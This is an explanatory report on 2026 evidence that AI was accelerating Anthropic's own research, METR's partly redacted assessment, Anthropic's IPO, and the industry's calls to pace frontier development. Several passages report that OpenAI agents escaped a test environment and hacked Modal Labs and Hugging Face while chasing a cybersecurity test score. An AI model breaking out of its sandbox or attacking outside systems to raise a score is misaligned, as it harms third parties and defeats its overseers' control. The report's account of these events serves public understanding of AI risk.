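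Forecasters also do not always err in the same direction. AI Digest, an organisation that Lifland co-founded, asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers. The forecasters overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% when the actual figure was 81%, but underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue by about half.

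## Anthropic's 2026 claims that AI is speeding up its own development

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about what follows once AI speeds up AI research. AI companies hold the best evidence of how much it has done so. In 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic published some of its data and let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine more.

Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering on 1 June. Three days later, it released *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that included previously unpublished company figures. On 26 October, it made its S-1 public, the document American law requires from a company before it offers shares. METR's assessment followed on 5 November, and trading began on 19 November.

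In under six months, the claim that AI was speeding up its own development had served as a research finding, a public warning and a reason to invest. Anthropic could make the same claim to shareholders, who would welcome a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and to people who would find it alarming because they doubt that humans can control the result. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the June figures were unaudited and came days after the filing.

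### What Anthropic published in June

Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, was doing a growing share of the work of building Claude. The table gives the main figures with the company's caveats. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that spring, produced the results in the last two rows.

| Measure | Result | Anthropic's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | Over 80% | Gaps in the records may make this too low |
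| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity |
| Output with AI compared with none, by employees' own estimates, March 2026 | 4 times (median of 130 people) | The true figure is probably somewhat lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76% | Changes in workload cause short-term swings |
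| Speed-up of code that trains a small AI model, April 2026 | About 52 times | Depends on how much room the starting code leaves |
| Better next step than the researcher's, in 129 moments | 64% | Researchers had gone off course in all of them |

These caveats are fuller than most companies would give. Even so, none of the figures measures how much faster Anthropic produces better models.

The code figures are the easiest to misread. Code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. (Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another.) But writing code is only part of research. Suppose research output is the amount of code multiplied by the amount of all other work, each raised to an exponent, with the two exponents adding up to one. If only the amount of code changes and its exponent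 is one third, eight times as much code doubles research output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. With an exponent of one fifth, research output rises by about half.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models and found that all of them implied researchers' output had more than doubled. The result assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. Anthropic's account makes that doubtful for most of the period, since many of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and that it had only recently caught up. Kwa adds that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

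*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, disputes the employees' estimate of 4 times. Taken literally, the figure would make AI as useful as having every technical employee work four hours for each real one, including time spent thinking and in meetings as well as coding. The writer considered that very unlikely. Anthropic had asked a narrower question, about output on projects that people would have been working on anyway. Anthropic also cites METR's finding that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

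For the speed test, Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The test is a fair way to compare models with each other and with a person on one task, and it shows a very large improvement. As Anthropic says in a footnote, a 52-fold speedup on this test does not mean that the company trains its real models 52 times faster.

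The test of next steps matters most for full recursive self-improvement, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that people still mostly do. Anthropic took real sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The test used 129 such moments, so each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

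Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. The two results allow a rough estimate for research as a whole. If researchers choose badly at a fraction q of all moments, Claude would do better at

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of them, which exceeds one half only when q is above 0.68. On these figures, Claude's judgement would beat the researchers' overall only if they took a wrong turn more than two times out of three. The improvement between models is therefore better evidence than the 64% itself.

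Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks is unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which it thinks is probably where things are heading, AI does most of the development work while people choose the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. "We are not there yet," the company writes, and full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". This is much more careful than Altman's announcement a year earlier that the takeoff had started.

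### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR says that Anthropic offered the access and that METR took no payment. METR did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

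METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models. It worked from records and what staff told it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its central measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

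That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

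An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the published benchmark data alone leave a lot of doubt. Most of the METR team nevertheless concluded, partly because of other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the answer. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

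The newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was an exception to an unchanged trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had proposed that Mythos Preview might just be a bigger model built with an unusual amount of computing power, in which case the pace of progress would later fall back. METR saw the computing figures and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

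What caused the change is less certain. METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Applied to the main result, that gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure that the AI Futures Project reached when it revised its dates. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

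METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic therefore has recursive self-improvement only in the broad sense, in which people still direct the work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding for a general audience as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, in a sentence that left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

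### Conclusions without the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment before METR published it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and it reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, internal forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

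Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. This reason is plausible, since a better training method would be valuable to a competitor, and if faster progress is dangerous, publishing the method would spread the danger. But a company with weak evidence could give the same reason, so it does not help readers judge how strong the evidence is.

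METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". To accept the finding, most readers have to trust METR, which in turn trusts data that Anthropic selected and supplied. Before November, people who believed Amodei about what was happening inside Anthropic had mainly his word and the company's essay. After that, they could also cite METR's evaluation.

Whether METR deserves that added trust depends on its record and independence. Its record with Anthropic is good. In May METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had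 counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR's independence is less complete. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said outside assessors should know how evaluations can go wrong, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR appears to meet that standard, but one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also concedes that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, and METR could only report that the check had been dropped.

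Mowshowitz reads the redactions as a sign that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. METR's description only partly supports this. It says that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Secret evidence can easily seem stronger than it is, because outsiders can't point out its faults. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let lawmakers judge the evidence without the company's permission and without giving it to competitors.

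### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of stronger models, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

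According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

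By early November, Anthropic had told investors in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued that Anthropic had already met it.

METR's 1.9 does not quite settle this. METR compared against Anthropic's average rate over nineteen months, which may have been a slow period, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate in the past. If the fastest earlier period was 20% above that average, 1.9 becomes about 1.6. The company was close to its threshold and may have passed it, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures whether it did.

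The episode complicates the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates. A company that wanted only to impress investors would have rounded 1.97 up to 2. In August Anthropic said publicly that it was below the threshold in its own safety policy, but it was less sure in private. Crossing the threshold would have led people to ask how the company planned to respond, so it had a reason to understate the acceleration as well as reasons to advertise it.

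### Does a doubled pace lead to an explosion?

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. If algorithms and computing power each contribute half of progress, and AI speeds up only the algorithms, these must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, which means that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour:

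labour needed = 3² = 9 times

Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra suggests a figure of around ten. That would be like giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside the company.

The estimate is surprisingly close to the result of informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But staff voted with emoji in a chat program, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour. If progress grew with labour to the power of 0.7, tripling progress would take only about five times as much labour. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

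If the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data show faster progress after October 2025 but do not establish that the acceleration will feed on itself. Progress may be speeding up continually, as in the cases with p above 1, or Anthropic may have gained once from coding agents and will now advance steadily at the new pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted parts of the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can see METR's conclusion on this central question but very little of its reasoning.

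The main technical doubt is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, and research often has no such check. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now lets them try far more. This is a real gain, but Brinsa points out that ten quick experiments can still produce nothing worth keeping. Benchmarks have the same weakness because they include only tasks that someone could score. METR says that the link between benchmarks and wider abilities is uncertain, and that Anthropic's models are reaching the top of many of them.

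Anthropic's best example of independent research has the same limit. In April it gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each attempt was scored by how much of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so the score was an imperfect guide to what the researchers wanted.

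Anthropic answers that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. It adds that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they learned to explain jokes. The company argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires that taste.

The first part of this answer is persuasive, and it would explain how METR could find a doubling while people still chose the direction. The last part goes too far. If people must always do 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes 20 times faster and no faster than that. For the gains to keep compounding, the human share has to keep shrinking, which requires judgement that, in this version of the argument, Claude will never have. Anthropic itself discusses this limit as Amdahl's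 law, and reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

### Closing the loop as a business plan

In June, Anthropic used "closing the loop" to mean a future stage in which AI agents build and train new models, and warned that this might make people more likely to lose control of AI. It described the same prospect to investors in its S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

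The two positions are consistent if Anthropic believes that others will build such systems anyway. But they limit the June essay's value as evidence, because a warning is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests, and this one describes what the company is trying to achieve.

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, equal to about twelve years of revenue at that rate. The commitments make sense only if the company keeps growing very fast. Revenue had risen 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards, so such growth is possible without an intelligence explosion, though faster research would make it easier to achieve.

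The danger received less space. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and calls it a striking admission. The warning is weaker evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than it appears, because companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, by contrast, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down to sound like a normal business.

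If he is right, that counts against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to attract investors. The prospectus was the obvious place to do so, but Anthropic mainly gave investors the hopeful side and kept the fuller account of the danger for essays addressed to the public and to governments.

The S-1 also sets out who will decide how to respond if the forecasts come true. The founders hold special Class F shares, which Mowshowitz expects them to use to run the company indefinitely. The founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself to its public mission. The trust will take charge only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a sound governing body but not one designed for AI safety.

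OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that their legal powers had little effect once the staff sided with Altman. At Anthropic, the founders and staff hold the legal power as well. This protects the company from shareholders who might want it to cut spending on safety. It also means the people who forecast full recursive self-improvement, and who profit from approaching it, will judge for themselves when it has become too dangerous.

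Investors accepted these terms. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, more than any company had ever raised in a public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The price valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026), so it had sold only about 5% of the company. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, but closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows.

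The sale shows that investors wanted a share of a fast-growing business. Its revenue was already enormous, so it is unclear from the sale how many of them had recursive self-improvement in mind.

Anthropic had told the public in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change which company led. Mowshowitz found the same position in the S-1, where Anthropic will not slow down alone except by admitting outside evaluators. The commitment to slow down if others do, like OpenAI's promise to help a rival that was close to AGI, depends on a condition that may never be met. Tom's Hardware wrote that an agreement among developers to slow down was "obviously not going to happen". In the months between the essay and the share sale, Amodei began asking governments and the other companies for such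 an agreement.

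## The 2026 calls to slow AI down and how governments answered

Between June and December 2026, people who run or work for the leading AI companies asked governments to help limit the pace of AI development. One of their main reasons was their own forecast that AI would soon take over AI research. An official who agreed would be relying on that forecast and, to some extent, on their advice about rules for their own industry.

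On 10 June Amodei wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder. The previous autumn, OpenAI had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now expected AI to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by then, alongside people.

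### A letter from the companies' own staff

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI paused its model training.

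A week later, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown.

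The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can say exactly how much this would speed up progress. Readers can find that a good reason to prepare without accepting any particular date. More than a thousand signatures are also better evidence of what insiders believe than one chief executive's essay. But signing took little courage, since according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Amodei signed the letter himself and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it by the next day.

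### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a claim that METR's assessment later supported in part. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The attack is documented, but that timeline depends on his forecast of how quickly AI will improve.

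He also said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him within hours, by Parekh's account, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia,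 disagreed.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a model's training or release. Companies could not proceed with models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

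The newest element was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November until at least January. Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

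Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. With the 60-day wait, each day of waiting buys about 2.1 days of delay, so a delay of one year would require

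365 / 2.1 ≈ 174 days

of waiting after each new model. The true figure is probably higher, because longer waits buy less delay per day. Amodei's proposed minimum therefore falls well short of the year or two he hoped to gain, unless the agency uses its power to extend it.

Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research would continue. Lifland's team had badly underestimated the acceleration of 2026, so this estimate deserves only modest trust. But any forecast that assumes research continues with a nearly equal model will show a short delay.

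Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks developers can make AI safe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he would stop the car instead.

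### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

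To measure progress they suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward the week before. A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

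A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model that gives each one a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A company that accepted a limit would therefore promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it met the conditions.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores back to GPT-3.5, although he said they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. An employee of METR, speaking personally, thought perplexity would be a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Those gains would not count toward a limit on computing power, but they would lower perplexity if they made the model better at predicting text.

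The same scores show a serious weakness in a limit based on perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. If the companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, it might have prevented very little of that progress.

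Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one splits the passage into four tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, because 8⁴ and 4⁶ both equal 4,096. Companies could avoid this by scoring each character, but they would still need to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

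Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). By this estimate, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and it might slow progress less than that because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

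On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Pachocki had, however, proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, with limits that depended on how well people could understand and monitor the models.

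Kaplan's objections are largely right, but perplexity could still serve as a warning sign, since a sudden improvement would alert outsiders to a much stronger model before its release. A binding limit needs more than a measure, and Altman and Brockman did not propose a first threshold, an inspector or a penalty, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called their two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

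### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, answered Amodei on the day of the first essay, saying that if frontier AI companies did not want to build superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel", and of wanting an official approval process to replace product liability, the law that lets injured people sue a manufacturer. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

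| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Left open | Slowing down proves necessary | Tools still to be developed |
| Amodei, September | Companies with government help, then governments together | Progress is too fast for safety work | Evaluators inside each company |
| Sacks, September | Each company | The threat of lawsuits | Courts, after harm occurs |
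| Amodei, November | A government agency | A significantly better model, or one without matching safeguards | Licensed testers and evaluators inside each company |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Companies by agreement | A perplexity score, until safeguards are adequate | Nobody named |

Sacks had a point about inconsistency, since a company that thinks its work is dangerous can slow down without a law. Anthropic and OpenAI did so briefly. OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. But a company that slows down alone may simply lose the lead to its rivals, as Anthropic had argued in June. If companies agree to limit what they produce, they may break antitrust law, and an adviser's post on social media would not protect them from a lawsuit.

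Product liability is also a weak defence against the disasters in question. Amodei notes that the attack on Hugging Face did very little economic damage, so a claim for damages would give a company little reason to prevent a larger attack. After a large enough disaster, no company could pay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Amodei's answer at length. He argues that regulation should add to liability, and that obeying the new rules should not shield a company from being sued. However, he wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care. This is more lenient than strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness and which the European Union will apply to software from 9 December.

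Whether the charge of regulatory capture holds depends on who would bear the cost of each rule. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If they cost $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $200 million. If these rules applied to every company, they would protect the leaders. By Parekh's account, Amodei would apply them only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would mainly burden a newcomer that was about to catch up.

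Where the law draws that line therefore matters. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The threshold is not absurdly low today, since Kaplan reported that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed limit. But computing gets cheaper, so Sacks was right that a fixed threshold would gradually cover companies far behind the frontier. Better algorithms would also let more dangerous models stay below it. Regulators could reduce these problems by updating the threshold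 regularly.

The waiting period would disadvantage the leaders most. Suppose one company is 60 days ahead of its closest rival and must wait 60 days before using its new model for research. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, the rival can finish an equal model on day 60 and use it at once. The leader loses its head start in research, though it could still sell its model. If instead every company must wait after each improvement in its own models, they stay in the same order but all move more slowly.

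A perplexity limit would also stop the company with the best pretraining first and let others catch up. Companies would then compete on reinforcement learning and sales, where a rich company has other advantages. An exemption from antitrust law carries the most obvious risk of capture, because competitors could use talks about safety to divide a market or exclude newcomers.

The November plan does not look designed only to protect Anthropic. It would let the government block the company's own training runs and let states pass stricter laws. But it also renewed Amodei's call for export controls on China, which suit Anthropic commercially. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not seem to expect the measures to hurt it much, though prices move for many reasons.

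### Should company heads set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was sincere but did not want him to design the rules. He argued that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, that the company would be asking the government to impose on its rivals what it already did itself, and that it would revise the proposals when they got in its way. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but, like Karpf, did not want to leave the solution to the companies, in this case Anthropic and OpenAI.

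Karpf's best argument is about the resident evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose large fines. He adds that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if the industry pays them equally well, they will depend on it. He expects a relationship like that between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its fraudulent accounts.

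Amodei's November outline partly addresses this, because it would make access a legal duty and let the government act on what evaluators find. Evaluators would still be tempted to join a lab, as Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team illustrates. Public funding and a ban on moving straight to a lab would help, but would also make it harder to recruit good people.

Lifland would rather have officials decide whether to block a model than let companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits. He accepts that these officials will have to make disputed judgements, because the science of assessing the risks is immature. People who would leave safety to the companies can argue, with some truth, that nobody else knows enough to set limits.

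Outsiders' ignorance also results partly from what companies choose to disclose. In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported one of these figures, that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development on its models, with human supervision. A regulator could demand the same figures from every company and check them. Insiders' knowledge also has limits, since OpenAI's staff did not prevent their own agents from attacking Hugging Face.

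Even perfect technical knowledge would not determine how much risk the public should accept in return for faster medical research. OpenAI concedes this when it writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

### How the American government responded

The Trump administration had acted before most of these proposals appeared. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, two days after Amodei asked for a power to block dangerous AI, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes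 the result as licensing in practice.

The order came before the attack on Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain it. Early access would let officials test a model themselves instead of relying on the company's description. The use of export controls suggests a concern about foreign access. But according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so the public record does not settle whether forecasts from the labs influenced it.

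When the companies asked for a slowdown in September, officials mostly told them to manage it themselves. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) collects their answers from one weekend. Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and blamed the warnings on negative forces. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Kevin Hassett, speaking for the administration, said it was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown. Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic".

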